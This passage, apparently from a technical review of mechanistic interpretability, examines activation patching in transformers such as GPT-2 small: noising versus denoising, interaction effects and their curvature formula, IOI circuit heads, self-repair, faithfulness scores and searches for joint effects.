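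The stream just before the component feeds both routes. In a noising run, the component's output is computed from the stream's value on the corrupted prompt, while the bypass carries the stream's clean value. The stream is therefore a recanting witness, like pneumonia in Avin and colleagues' AZT example.

*Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) gives a formal test for whether a treatment's effect along a chosen set of paths to the outcome can be worked out from data. If there are no hidden variables, it can be worked out exactly when the set has no recanting witness. A recanting witness is a variable that the treatment affects directly, where the step from the treatment to that variable begins both a path in the set and a path outside it. If there is a recanting witness, two causal models can have the same diagram and agree on every possible observation and experiment, but still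 disagree about the effect.

Patching avoids this problem, but the experimenter must choose whether the bypass carries the clean value or the corrupted one. The component's effect may depend on that choice.

### The interaction from four runs

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured both effects for all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts. They built the corrupted prompts in the pABC style, with three unrelated names. Head 9.9, a Name Mover, copies the indirect object's name to the output. Let c be the average logit difference in the ordinary corrupted run and d the average in the ordinary clean run. The four runs then give:

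| | Rest of the model on the corrupted prompt | Rest of the model on the clean prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9 has its corrupted output | c | d − 0.294 |
| 9.9 has its clean output | c + 2.575 | d |
| Effect of 9.9 | 2.575 | 0.294 |

When the rest of the model is processing unrelated names, adding the head's clean output raises the score by 2.575 points, which is the pure indirect effect. When the rest of the model is processing the clean prompt, removing that output lowers the score by only 0.294 points, which is the total indirect effect. The interaction is 0.294 − 2.575 = −2.281. The values of c and d cancel.

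We can also read the table across instead of down. Switching everything else from corrupted to clean changes the output by d − c − 0.294 if head 9.9's output is corrupted, and by d − c − 2.575 if it is clean. The difference is again −2.281, so the head's effect depends on the rest of the model by the same amount as the rest of the model's effect depends on the head.

The pure indirect effect is the path-specific effect through the component with the bypass held at baseline, and the pure direct effect is the path-specific effect through the bypass with the component held at baseline.

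### Why curvature produces it

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove a formula for the interaction. As before, h and r are the clean outputs of the component and of the bypass, and h′ and r′ are the corrupted ones. The changes are

δ_M = h − h′ and δ_B = r − r′

Let Ψ(z) be the model's output as a function of z, the residual stream just after the component. The four runs evaluate Ψ at the corners of a parallelogram, which starts at z′ = r′ + h′ and has δ_M and δ_B as its sides. The proof has four steps:

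1. Define g(s, t) = Ψ(z′ + s·δ_M + t·δ_B). Raising s from 0 to 1 moves the component from corrupted to clean, and raising t does the same for the bypass.
2. The pure indirect effect is g(1, 0) − g(0, 0), and the total indirect effect is g(1, 1) − g(0, 1).
3. Each of these equals the average slope of g in the s direction, the first along the edge where t = 0 and the second along the edge where t = 1. The interaction is therefore the average amount by which that slope changes when t goes from 0 to 1.
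4. A change in slope is the average of a second derivative. The second derivative of Ψ in the directions δ_M and δ_B is δ_Mᵀ H(z) δ_B, where H is the Hessian.

This gives

interaction = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

where H̄ is the Hessian averaged over the parallelogram. In words, the interaction is the component's change times the average curvature of the later layers times the bypass's change.

In the formula, the interaction is zero when the later layers are affine over the parallelogram, because they have no curvature there. It is also zero when the component or the bypass has the same output on both prompts, or when the two changes enter as separate terms, because only curvature that links δ_M to δ_B contributes to the interaction.

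The formula requires a smooth function. The softmax, layer normalisation and the activation functions of most current language models are smooth, but a ReLU is not smooth at zero. The conditions for a zero interaction still apply to a ReLU, because they follow directly from the outputs of the four runs.

The later head multiplies a query by a key. Suppose each is a single number, the component raises the key by 2, and the bypass raises the query by 3. The mixed second derivative of query × key is 1, so the interaction in the product is 2 × 1 × 3 = 6. If the query starts at 0, changing the key alone doesn't change the product, so the component's whole effect is interaction.

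The sign of the interaction can depend on the baseline. Suppose that the output is a sigmoid of one entry of the stream, and that the component and the bypass each add 4 to this entry:

| Entry at baseline | Neither changed | One changed | Both changed | Pure indirect | Total indirect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −8 | 0.000 | 0.018 | 0.500 | 0.018 | 0.482 | +0.464 |
| −4 | 0.018 | 0.500 | 0.982 | 0.482 | 0.482 | 0 |
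| 0 | 0.500 | 0.982 | 1.000 | 0.482 | 0.018 | −0.464 |

In the first row the curve bends upwards, so each change makes the other more effective, as in an AND gate. In the last row the curve flattens out, so either change alone is nearly enough, as in an OR gate. In the middle row the curve bends both ways and its average curvature is zero, so a zero interaction does not prove that the later layers are affine.

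The second-order corrections to attribution patching also use a Hessian, but they multiply it on both sides by the change in the same component, so they don't measure how that component interacts with the rest of the model.

The formula also implies a limit on the interaction's size:

|interaction| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ · ‖δ_B‖ · (largest curvature anywhere in the parallelogram)

Halving both changes from the same baseline reduces the limit to a quarter or less. The interaction can therefore only be small when the model processes the two prompts almost identically. The limit can be far above the actual interaction, because the later layers may curve strongly in directions that neither change follows.

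### Where the two rankings disagree

Most studies use patching to rank components, and an interaction matters less if it leaves the order unchanged. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore compared the ranking by noising with the ranking by denoising. A rank correlation of 1 means that the two orders are identical, and 0 means that they are unrelated:

| Task and corrupted prompt | Rank correlation |
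|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | 0.996 |
| IOI, names swapped | 0.919 |
| IOI, three unrelated names (pABC) | 0.509 |
| Lowest value in larger models | 0.10 |

For subject–verb agreement, the choice between noising and denoising hardly matters. For IOI, how much it matters depends on the corrupted prompt. The second and third rows use the same task, but swapping two names changes less of the model's computation than replacing all the names and removing the repetition. At 0.10, knowing how components rank by noising is almost no help in predicting how they rank by denoising.

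Rank correlation can be high even when interactions are large. If denoising gave three heads effects of 1, 2 and 3, and noising gave them 2, 4 and 6, the rankings would agree perfectly although interaction made up half of each total indirect effect. With swapped names, however, the interactions also nearly disappear.

Interactions also occur in models other than GPT-2 and between components other than attention heads. *Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026) found that patching two layers of OLMo-2 models together had a larger effect than the separate patches would suggest.

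Results are very different in transformers that people have built by hand. Tracr is a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, so researchers know exactly which component performs each step. Vaidyanathan and colleagues looked for interactions in models compiled with Tracr and found none in 99 of 129 cases. One likely reason is that a person writing a program has no need to include spare copies of a step. If a later step also reads only the output of one earlier component, that component has the same effect whatever arrives by the bypass.

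This is a problem because compiled models are attractive benchmarks. Sharkey and colleagues list them among the ways to test an interpretability method against a known answer, and mention a circuit-finding tool that its developers validated on a simple model with a known algorithm. When the interaction is zero, noising and denoising return the same number, so the benchmark can't show which one fails on models where they differ. A method that scores components one at a time could recover every Tracr program of this kind, because the effects are additive, and still do badly on a trained model, where backup heads and conditional effects are common.

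### Backup, context-specific and harmful heads

The IOI circuit is a better test, because researchers already knew the heads' roles. The next table shows some of the circuit's heads. The ranks are among all 144 heads, from the one that helps most to the one that hurts most:

| Head | Group | Pure indirect (rank) | Interaction | Total indirect (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name Mover | 2.575 (1) | −2.281 | 0.294 (12) |
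| 9.6 | Name Mover | 1.085 (2) | −1.558 | −0.473 (142) |
| 10.0 | Name Mover | 0.821 (3) | −0.443 | 0.378 (10) |
| 10.10 | Backup Name Mover | 0.481 (4) | −0.368 | 0.113 (20) |
| 9.0 | Backup Name Mover | 0.076 (12) | −0.100 | −0.024 (128) |
| 8.6 | S-Inhibition | −0.021 (133) | 1.236 | 1.214 (1) |
| 7.9 | S-Inhibition | 0.197 (8) | 0.794 | 0.991 (3) |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 (19) | 1.062 | 1.082 (2) |
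| 3.0 | Duplicate Token | 0.000 (63) | 0.544 | 0.544 (5) |
| 4.11 | Previous Token | 0.001 (62) | 0.451 | 0.451 (7) |
| 10.7 | Negative Name Mover | −1.614 (144) | 0.365 | −1.249 (144) |
| 11.10 | Negative Name Mover | −0.849 (143) | 0.021 | −0.828 (143) |

Vaidyanathan and colleagues see three patterns in these numbers.

The Name Movers and the backup heads that resemble them have negative interactions. Their contribution shrinks when the rest of the circuit also runs on the clean prompt, so noising underrates them. Head 9.6 is the most extreme case. Path patching had identified it as one of the three heads that write the correct name to the output, but noising it raises the logit difference by 0.473. Noising alone would therefore rank it as the third most harmful head in the model. Self-repair could explain this.

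The Duplicate Token, Induction and Previous Token heads have positive interactions and pure effects close to zero. Their signals matter only if the right components receive them in the right state, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues call them context-specific. The S-Inhibition heads mostly fit this pattern too, though three of the four have pure effects between 0.13 and 0.25. The fourth, head 8.6, ranks first in importance among all 144 heads by noising but 133rd by denoising.

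In the third pattern, harmful heads have negative pure effects and positive interactions. Both Negative Name Movers do less damage in the clean run than in the corrupted one. The evidence for a distinct pattern is weak, since there are only two such heads and head 11.10's interaction is just 0.021.

The labels don't fit every head. Of the eight Backup Name Movers, five have a negative interaction and three don't. The four that behave like ordinary Name Movers all have negative interactions. Three of those four have about the same effect whether or not the Name Movers are working, so they must be redundant with something other than the Name Movers.

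Context-specific and harmful heads both have positive interactions, so telling them apart also requires their pure effects. Heimersheim and Nanda's AND and OR gates capture part of this. A context-specific head behaves like one input of an AND gate, but that description isn't useful for a harmful head, which hurts the task less when the other heads are active.

Noising and denoising miss different heads in the circuit. The top 26 heads by noising include 19 of the circuit's 26, and the top 26 by denoising include 14. Denoising misses eight of the nine Duplicate Token, Induction and Previous Token heads, while noising includes all nine but misses head 9.6 and some of the backup heads. Together the two lists contain 23 of the circuit's heads. The other three are harmful in both directions and are among the four lowest-ranked heads in both rankings, so checking the bottom of the rankings as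 well would find them. This is a good reason to run both directions, although seven heads in the noising list and twelve in the denoising list are outside the circuit.

### Whether denoising isolates a component

Noising can mix a component's effect with an interaction, but denoising doesn't isolate the effect either. Despite its name, the pure indirect effect that denoising measures depends on the corrupted background, which is as much a particular context as the clean one. Head 9.9's effect of 2.575 points, for example, was measured while the rest of the model was processing a prompt about three unrelated people.

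That background explains the near-zero effects of the context-specific heads. Suppose the clean prompt is about John and Mary and the corrupted one is about Alice, Bob and Charlie. Restoring Induction head 5.5 in the corrupted run gives later heads a clean signal about where the repeated name first occurred. The Name Movers could use this signal to select which name to copy, but they can only copy from the prompt, which contains neither "Mary" nor "John". The logit difference between "Mary" and "John" therefore barely changes, even if the signal reaches the Name Movers intact. Restoring head 9.9 does change the logit difference, because its clean output already contains "Mary".

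A zero pure effect here means only that head 5.5 can't shift the output toward "Mary" in that setting. It doesn't show that the head contributes nothing of its own or that noising inflates its importance. The head's 1.082-point effect under noising also doesn't show that it could add that much in every context.

Using more similar prompts, such as those with swapped names, may reduce the interaction, but noising then misses the induction heads. Their δ_M is probably close to zero for such prompts, which removes the effect along with the interaction. Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that the pABC prompts make these heads visible because the heads' contribution is almost entirely interaction.

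The pure effect also varies between prompts of the same kind. For 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, its standard deviation across the 1,000 pairs is larger than the absolute value of its mean. This comparison is not very informative for ten of them, whose means are within about 0.03 of zero, but it also holds for heads with substantial effects, such as head 10.0, which has a mean of 0.82 and a standard deviation of about 1.05. The averages over this set of prompts are precise because there are so many pairs, but a head's effect on any one pair can be quite different.

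### Reporting the interaction

Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that researchers should measure and report the interaction rather than try to remove it. They consider two ways of removing it, both of which have predictable failures. One is to change the estimator, for example from noising to denoising, but denoising loses the context-specific heads. The other is to patch larger units than single components, but a group of components has its own bypass, so it can interact with the rest of the model just as a single head can.

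Only testing every combination of components is guaranteed to account for all interactions. This is infeasible even for GPT-2 small, whose 144 attention heads form about 2 × 10⁴³ possible sets.

Like Ikram and VanderWeele in epidemiology, they treat the interaction as a finding. In a patching study, a large interaction suggests that the conclusion may depend on the choice of prompts, and that ranking components by their separate effects will miss mechanisms that appear only when several components change together. A small interaction makes it safer to patch in either direction, at least for the prompts in the study.

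Measuring the interaction takes little extra computation for what it can reveal. For one pair of prompts and all the heads of GPT-2 small, adding the denoising runs to the noising runs raises the total from 146 to 290. The resulting values are harder to interpret. In the IOI circuit they match the heads' roles well, but this circuit was an unusually good case because its heads form groups with distinct functions, the corrupted prompts had been designed to expose them, and researchers had already worked out the roles. Where a function is spread over many components, each interaction is a mixture of many relationships and may have no simple interpretation. Vaidyanathan and colleagues say that measuring interactions does not remove the need for combinatorial search, though it could help to narrow the search.

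A single component's interaction combines the contributions of everything on its bypass. Induction head 5.5 and Negative Name Mover 10.7 both have positive interactions with the rest of the model. But when Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched each of them with an S-Inhibition head, the joint effect for 5.5 was smaller than the sum of the two separate effects, while for 10.7 it was larger.

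## Why separate effects do not sum to joint effects

Researchers usually patch components one at a time, rank them by effect, and then treat the top-ranked components as a group. They call the group a circuit, test it by patching everything outside it, or delete it to remove a behaviour. The individual effects predict the results of these joint interventions only if the effects are additive.

Separate effects can fail to sum to the joint effect even in a linear network. Suppose component A passes a signal of 1 to component B, which passes it on to the output. Noising A lowers the output by 1, and so does noising B. Noising both also lowers it by 1, because overwriting B already blocks the signal from A. The separate effects sum to 2 because both include the same signal. Nonlinear steps are a second cause of mismatch, and in a real network the two causes are hard to separate.

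### Interactions of pairs and larger groups

Vaidyanathan and colleagues give an exact formula for the mismatch. Let E(C) be the fall in the output when a researcher noises all the components in a set C together. For a single component, E is the total indirect effect. Then

E(C) = sum of E over the single components in C + sum of I over every group of two or more components in C

where I is a group's interaction. For a pair and for a group of three it is

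I(A, B) = E(A, B) − E(A) − E(B)

I(A, B, D) = E(A, B, D) − E(A, B) − E(A, D) − E(B, D) + E(A) + E(B) + E(D)

and the signs keep alternating for larger groups. The formula holds for any network, because each interaction is simply whatever the smaller groups leave unexplained.

For a pair, I(A, B) is also how much A's effect changes when B is already noised. It is −1 for the chain above and for the two inputs of an AND gate, and +1 for the two inputs of an OR gate. These signs are the reverse of those for a component's interaction with the rest of the model, because effects here are measured from the clean run instead of the corrupted one.

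Measuring all the pairs may not be enough to predict the effect of noising a larger group. In the earlier example of an output that needs at least two of three components to be 1, noising one component has no effect, while noising any two, or all three, lowers the output by 1. Each of the three pairs therefore has an interaction of 1, and the group of three has an interaction of 1 − 3 + 0 = −2. Adding only the individual effects and pair interactions would predict a joint effect of 3 instead of 1.

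A milder example comes from GPT-2 small, which should continue "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of early MLPs with averages over prompts whose first year ends in 01. Replacing MLP 1's output alone lowered the score for correct endings by 0.374, and replacing MLP 2's alone lowered it by 0.517. Replacing both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum. If the early MLPs only formed a chain, replacing any two together would lower the score by less than the sum of their separate effects, so MLP 2 must partly duplicate what MLP 1 does.

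### Removing the IOI circuit, and everything else

The same researchers split GPT-2 small's attention heads into the 26 in the IOI circuit and the 118 outside it, and noised each set with prompts about three unrelated names:

| Heads noised | Average fall in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The 26 in the circuit | 4.75 |
| The 118 outside it | 1.44 |
| All 144 | 3.68 |

The separate effects sum to 6.19, so the interaction is −2.52, allowing for rounding. Noising every head does less damage than noising the circuit alone, and this holds for 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs.

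The architecture explains part of this. GPT-2 computes its answer at the last position, where the token is "to" in both prompts, and information from other positions reaches it only through attention heads. When every head is set to its corrupted output, the last position has the same activations as in an ordinary run on the corrupted prompt. The 3.68 is therefore the total effect of changing the prompt. The corrupted prompt mentions neither Mary nor John, so its logit difference should be close to zero on average. Noising the circuit alone has an effect about a point larger than the total effect, which leaves "John" with a higher logit than "Mary". Noising the other heads as well removes that gap.

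So the outside heads add 1.44 to the logit difference when the circuit is working and subtract 1.08 when it isn't. Vaidyanathan and colleagues report this reversal but don't identify its mechanism. The outside heads still receive a prompt in which "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, and some of them may favour the more frequent name. When the circuit is working, its signals about the repeated name may steer these heads away from "John", as they do the Name Movers. Confirming this would require an experiment on the outside heads.

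The circuit's importance also depends on the order of removal. Removing it first has an effect of 4.75 points, but removing it after the other heads has an effect of only 2.24 points.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, had seen a similar pattern when they removed connections instead of heads. Patching the whole model hurt less than patching only the IOI circuit. The pattern disappeared when they set activations to zero instead, which fits the explanation above, since no prompt would produce a state in which all the activations are zero.

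Inside the circuit, heads that work in sequence have overlapping effects. Noising S-Inhibition head 8.6 lowers the score by 1.214 points and noising Induction head 5.5 lowers it by 1.082. Noising both lowers it by 1.793, less than the sum of 2.296, because 8.6 relies on the position signal that 5.5 helps to supply. All 36 pairs of an S-Inhibition head with a Duplicate Token, Induction or Previous Token head have negative interactions, though some are tiny. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports overlap on a larger scale, comparing five induction heads with the rest of their group. In four models, the effect of the five heads plus the effect of the rest is well over the effect of the whole group.

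### Self-repair

The Hydra effect occurs when later parts of a model make up for what an ablation removes. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on 1,209 factual prompts. They measured each layer's direct contribution to the top answer's logit, then replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts. They expected the logit to fall by at least the direct contribution, since the replacement might also damage later layers. For most layers and prompts, it fell by less.

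Ablating attention layer 18, for example, made attention layer 20 contribute more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Late MLPs, which normally lower the top answer's logit, lowered it less. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the network, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Wang and colleagues had suggested that backup heads come from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. Dropout can't be the explanation here, because the developers trained this model without it.

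McGrath and colleagues illustrate the two responses with a small model. An early component has the value x, which normally equals the input u, and the output is x + f:

- Erasure: f = −x. The output is always 0.
- Self-repair: f = 0 as long as x = u, and f = u otherwise. The output is always u.

Setting x to zero doesn't change the output under either erasure or self-repair, so an ablation can't distinguish them. Erasing a fixed share of what earlier heads write is a linear operation, so the heads' effects still add. Self-repair is nonlinear because the backup starts only when the main component fails, so the separate effects of ablating the two don't sum to the effect of ablating both.

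Rushing and Nanda found evidence of erasure in individual neurons. In Llama-7B, they ablated a head just before the last MLP and examined the tokens where that head's direct contribution was largest. In over 40% of these cases, a single neuron compensated for at least a tenth of the contribution. In Pythia-160M, many of the neurons that compensated most had been working against the answer before the ablation and did so less afterwards. The neurons that did this varied from prompt to prompt.

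They also discuss a more speculative explanation, in which each layer improves on the prediction already in the residual stream. If an early head fails to copy a name, a later head that can do the same job copies it because it hasn't been copied yet. In support, they report that Backup Name Movers start copying names when given the residual stream that the Name Movers normally read. However, Previous Token and Induction heads don't seem to have such backups, which is evidence against the explanation.

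Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that apparent self-repair is mostly opposition that was already there before the ablation. A single ablation can't show whether a later component switches on or responds in proportion to the change, so they changed the signal gradually. In four models that judge statements true or false, they found one or two neurons that carry just over half of the verdict. They moved these neurons in steps from their activation on one statement to their activation on its opposite, and measured how much 81 later neurons and other directions contributed at each step.

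Of the 81 components, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those opposed the verdict neurons' signal. The responses were nearly linear. Lines fitted to the responses at three steps predicted those at two intermediate steps with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91, depending on the model. This is good evidence against a sudden switch, although other smooth curves might fit as well. The responses flattened out beyond the natural range of activations. The researchers had selected the 81 for writing words related to truth or falsity, so the proportions may not hold for other components. In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same rule.

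Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in ordinary runs, each layer tends to undo part of what the previous layer has just written in five of seven model families. They didn't find this in GPT-2, the source of much of the evidence about backup heads.

Even if a network responds linearly to changes in each component alone, the effects of two components may not add. In the models with two verdict neurons, making small changes to both neurons at once moved the later directions by more than the sum of the movements from changing each alone. Ahmad and colleagues explain that when only one neuron changes, the other still carries part of the signal.

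The amount of self-repair may also depend on model size. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) ablated heads that retrieve the correct name in the IOI task. Ablating ten heads in GPT-2 XL produced 0.97 logits of repair, of which 0.32 came from weaker suppression of the answer, 0.51 from other components, and the rest from the final normalisation. They then compared Pythia models using ablations that removed 0.5 logits of direct contribution from each. The 410-million-parameter model made up all of it, while the 12-billion-parameter model still lost about 0.38 logits. Larger models normally suppress the answer less, so they have less suppression to reduce.

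Ablation might therefore underestimate retrieval heads by less in large models. But interactions in general may not shrink with size, since the rank correlation between noising and denoising on the IOI task falls from 0.509 in GPT-2 small to 0.15 in GPT-2 medium.

### Causes that hide each other

Patching relies on a counterfactual idea of causation, which treats A as a cause of B if B would not have happened without A. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) argues that this test misses causes in predictable ways. Suppose Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so by this test neither rock broke it. Philosophers call this overdetermination. If Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's would have broken the bottle a moment later, her rock pre-empts his.

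Mueller classes backup heads and the Hydra effect as pre-emption. Pre-emption is easier to investigate than overdetermination, because a researcher can remove a known component and see which others become important. With overdetermination, there may be no known component to start from. Even pre-emption can hide both causes if the backup fully compensates for the removed component, as it nearly did when Wang and colleagues knocked out all three Name Movers.

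Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured how much each Backup Name Mover's effect grows when the Name Movers are gone:

| Head | Effect with Name Movers intact | Effect with Name Movers noised |
|---|---|---|
| 10.2 | 0.052 | 0.312 |
| 10.6 | 0.177 | 0.274 |
| 11.9 | 0.045 | 0.111 |
| 11.2 | −0.359 | 0.237 |
| 9.7 | 0.336 | 0.364 |
| 10.10 | 0.113 | 0.098 |
| 10.1 | 0.110 | 0.127 |
| 9.0 | −0.024 | −0.015 |

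Head 10.2 acts as a backup, and 11.2 changes from harmful to helpful. The heads in the last three rows resemble Name Movers but hardly respond when the Name Movers are disabled. Part of the discrepancy may arise because Wang and colleagues selected the eight heads by their direct effects after a knockout that replaced activations with their averages, while this table gives their total effects after patching in activations from another prompt.

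Several components in a neural network usually each contribute something, so patching one alone has some measurable effect. Mueller accepts this, and wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated true simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. The two MLPs in the year task are an intermediate case, since each has a clear effect alone but the pair has a larger effect than expected. But Mueller argues that researchers still apply a cut-off when deciding what belongs in a circuit, and a component whose effect is mostly hidden will fall below it. If models store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, patching components one at a time will consistently miss the more redundant kinds.

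Mueller recommends both removing components where they are active and activating them where they are normally inactive, which extends the advice to run both noising and denoising. Doing both finds the inputs of an OR gate, but not the components in the two-out-of-three example.

### What a faithfulness score measures

To test faithfulness, researchers patch everything outside a circuit at once, so the score includes every interaction among the outside components. In the IOI experiment above, noising the 118 outside heads removes 1.44 of 3.68 points, which leaves the circuit with 61% of the total effect. Wang and colleagues got 87% from a test that patched in average activations and kept each head only at its own token position.

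Miller and colleagues list six choices behind such a score, including whether to patch whole components or single connections, what to replace them with, and at which token positions to patch. Seven earlier studies had used seven different combinations. For the IOI circuit, patching connections instead of components gave much higher scores, with a median above 100% when the researchers took the circuit's token positions into account. Other combinations gave scores below 0%. A score above 100% means that the circuit's output favors the right name more strongly than the full model's output does, perhaps because the test has removed components that work against that name.

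The score even depends on whether one averages over prompts before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the full model's. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2/2.05, or 98%. Dividing first gives 75% and 1,000%, which average to 538%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which gives the lower scores in the real data too.

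Scores also vary widely between prompts, even when the method is fixed. Miller and colleagues found that scores for the middle half of prompts could span as much as 50 percentage points, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can therefore have a good average score even if it does far too much on some prompts and nothing on others.

The choice of ablation method can change which circuit counts as correct. In one small compiled model, a connection carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. The connection belongs in the circuit if it is tested by setting it to zero, which breaks the model, but not if it is tested by patching it from another input, which changes nothing. Three search algorithms had failed to recover the supposed true circuit. All three recovered it perfectly after Miller and colleagues redefined it to match the ablation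 that the algorithms used and had them all score connections.

Shi and colleagues replaced the single score with three strict tests:

1. The circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to outperform each other on any given prompt.
2. With the circuit removed, the remaining model's performance should be statistically independent of the full model's.
3. Removing any connection should matter more than removing one from a random path that the researchers have added to the circuit.

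Two circuits in compiled models passed all three tests. A circuit for repeating patterns passed the second and third, and one for completing Python documentation passed only the third. The circuits for IOI and for the year task passed none. Both were still more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, so they are far from arbitrary. But Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's connections, and about half of the year-task circuit's, with little loss of faithfulness. As they removed more from the IOI circuit, its faithfulness sometimes rose again, and they link this to the heads that work against the correct answer.

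### Searching for sets

GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs. Measuring every pair takes one patched run per pair for each prompt, which is feasible for a small model. But the heads also form 487,344 groups of three, and 2¹⁴⁴ subsets in total, so researchers have to decide which sets to test.

One way to measure joint effects without testing every combination of components is to group the components by function and patch whole groups. Wang and colleagues found the backup heads in the IOI circuit this way. The circuit has seven groups, so there are only 128 combinations to test. But the method depends on choosing the right groups, and the eight Backup Name Movers, which form one group, don't behave alike.

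Greedy search adds components one at a time by their joint effect, so it doesn't need predefined groups. Vig and colleagues used it to study gender bias. Choosing 26 of GPT-2 small's heads this way takes 3,419 patched runs per prompt. The search accounts for interactions with the components it has already chosen, but it can miss a group whose members have no effect until several change. In the two-out-of-three example, its first step would find no effect.

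A set that removes a behaviour may also fail to bring it back, so Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, score both. They gave Pythia-410M sequences of 200 symbols, either 50 Bs and 150 Cs or the reverse, and measured how much the change in counts moved the logit difference between two arbitrary answer words. For each candidate set of heads they calculated

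removal = 1 − |count effect left after zeroing the heads| / |count effect|

recovery = 1 − |count effect − change caused by patching the heads| / |count effect|

Recovery is the average of patching from the first sequence into the second and the other way round, and it penalises a patch that overshoots. A greedy search then maximised the average of removal and recovery. The last column shows the total for equally many heads chosen by their separate patching effects:

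| Order of symbols | Heads | Removal | Recovery | Total | Total, heads ranked separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bs first | 1 | 0.906 | 0.974 | 1.880 | 1.865 |
| Cs first | 12 | 0.655 | 0.759 | 1.414 | 1.285 |
| Alternating | 3 | 0.916 | 0.914 | 1.830 | 1.695 |
| Random | about 7 | 0.866 | 0.823 | 1.689 | 1.520 |

Joint search did better in every row. The first set has only one head, though, so interactions between selected heads can't explain the difference there. Three of the four orders produce just one sequence for each count, so the results don't show how much the scores would vary between prompts. In a separate test with written reports, removing eight heads that the search had chosen using only symbols lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads from the same layers.

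*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) shows that restoring a single head can be a poor guide to the effect of restoring a whole set. It covers 54 sets of heads whose removal impairs a model in a chosen way. With a set removed, the median score on 15 questions was 4. Restoring the whole set raised it to 8, while restoring only the most helpful of the heads tested raised it to 5.5. This gap is partly due to how the sets were selected, because the search produced a set of several heads only when no single head was enough.

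Joint search still relies partly on single effects. To reduce computation, Li and colleagues first cut the model's 384 heads to 192 by their direct contributions, and then to 48 by patching them one at a time. Either step could remove a head that has a good backup before the search tests the two together.

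## Testing whether a measured effect holds when another component changes

Researchers often explain a circuit using effects they measured one head at a time. If patching head B raises the logit difference by 0.5, they may assume the increase would still be 0.5 after an earlier head, A, changes. Kadu and colleagues show that patching one head at a time usually can't test this assumption, and propose an experiment that can.

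### Two mechanisms that fit the same patches

Suppose A feeds B, and a single number, a or b, summarises each head's output. Both numbers are 0 on the clean prompt, and B normally computes b = 2a. Here are two hypotheses about how the later layers turn these numbers into a logit difference:

mechanism 1: a + 0.5b

mechanism 2: a + 0.5b − 0.5a(b − 2a)

| Run | a | b | Mechanism 1 | Mechanism 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
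| Ordinary run | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Patch B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Patch A, let B recompute | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Patch A, hold B at its clean value | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Patch both | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |

Ordinary patching changes one head at a time, so it includes only the first three runs, where the two mechanisms give the same results. In the last two runs, A has changed, and raising b from 0 to 1 still adds 0.5 under mechanism 1 but adds nothing under mechanism 2.

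More single patches with other values would not help. When a researcher patches A, B recomputes, so the two numbers stay on the line b = 2a. When the researcher patches B, A keeps its clean value, so they stay on the line a = 0. The extra term in mechanism 2 is zero on both lines. For any affine connection b = ma + c, where a₀ is A's clean value, the hidden term is

(a − a₀)(b − ma − c)

The term's first factor is zero whenever A is clean, and its second factor is zero whenever B has the value it computes from A. Adding any multiple of the term to a mechanism therefore doesn't change the mechanism's predictions for single patches.

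To measure how much single patches can miss, Kadu and colleagues consider all polynomial hypotheses of degree three or less. With two components, such a polynomial has ten coefficients, one for each of the terms 1, a, b, a², ab, b², a³, a²b, ab² and b³. Along each of the two lines it becomes a cubic in one variable, with four coefficients, and the two cubics must agree at the clean state, where the lines cross. Single patches therefore fix 4 + 4 − 1 = 7 numbers and leave 3 of the 10 dimensions undetermined. These are the hidden term and its products with a and b.

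| Components | Dimensions | Visible to single patches | Invisible | Invisible share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 7 | 3 | 30.0% |
| 3 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 50.0% |
| 4 | 35 | 13 | 22 | 62.9% |
| 5 | 56 | 16 | 40 | 71.4% |

Setting every component independently to four different values would determine all the coefficients. For five components, that takes 4⁵ = 1,024 runs.

If a researcher holds B at its clean value b₀ whenever A changes, the runs cannot detect (a − a₀)(b − b₀) or its multiples, which again make up three of the ten dimensions. Patching A both ways, once letting B recompute and once holding it at b₀, leaves only one dimension undetected.

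### Affine connections hide more than curved ones

If the later layers were affine, components A and B could not interact. However, an affine connection from A to B makes an interaction in the later layers harder to detect.

A hidden term has to be zero at every value that B takes as A changes. If B moves along a straight line, multiplying the line's equation by (a − a₀) gives a hidden term of degree 2. Layer normalisation makes the path a curve whose lowest-degree polynomial equation has degree 4, so the lowest-degree hidden term has degree 5. The curve produced by a softmax between two positions, or by a sigmoid gate, satisfies no polynomial equation, so no hidden term can be a polynomial. Single patches produce more varied states when the path is curved, so fewer hypotheses fit them all.

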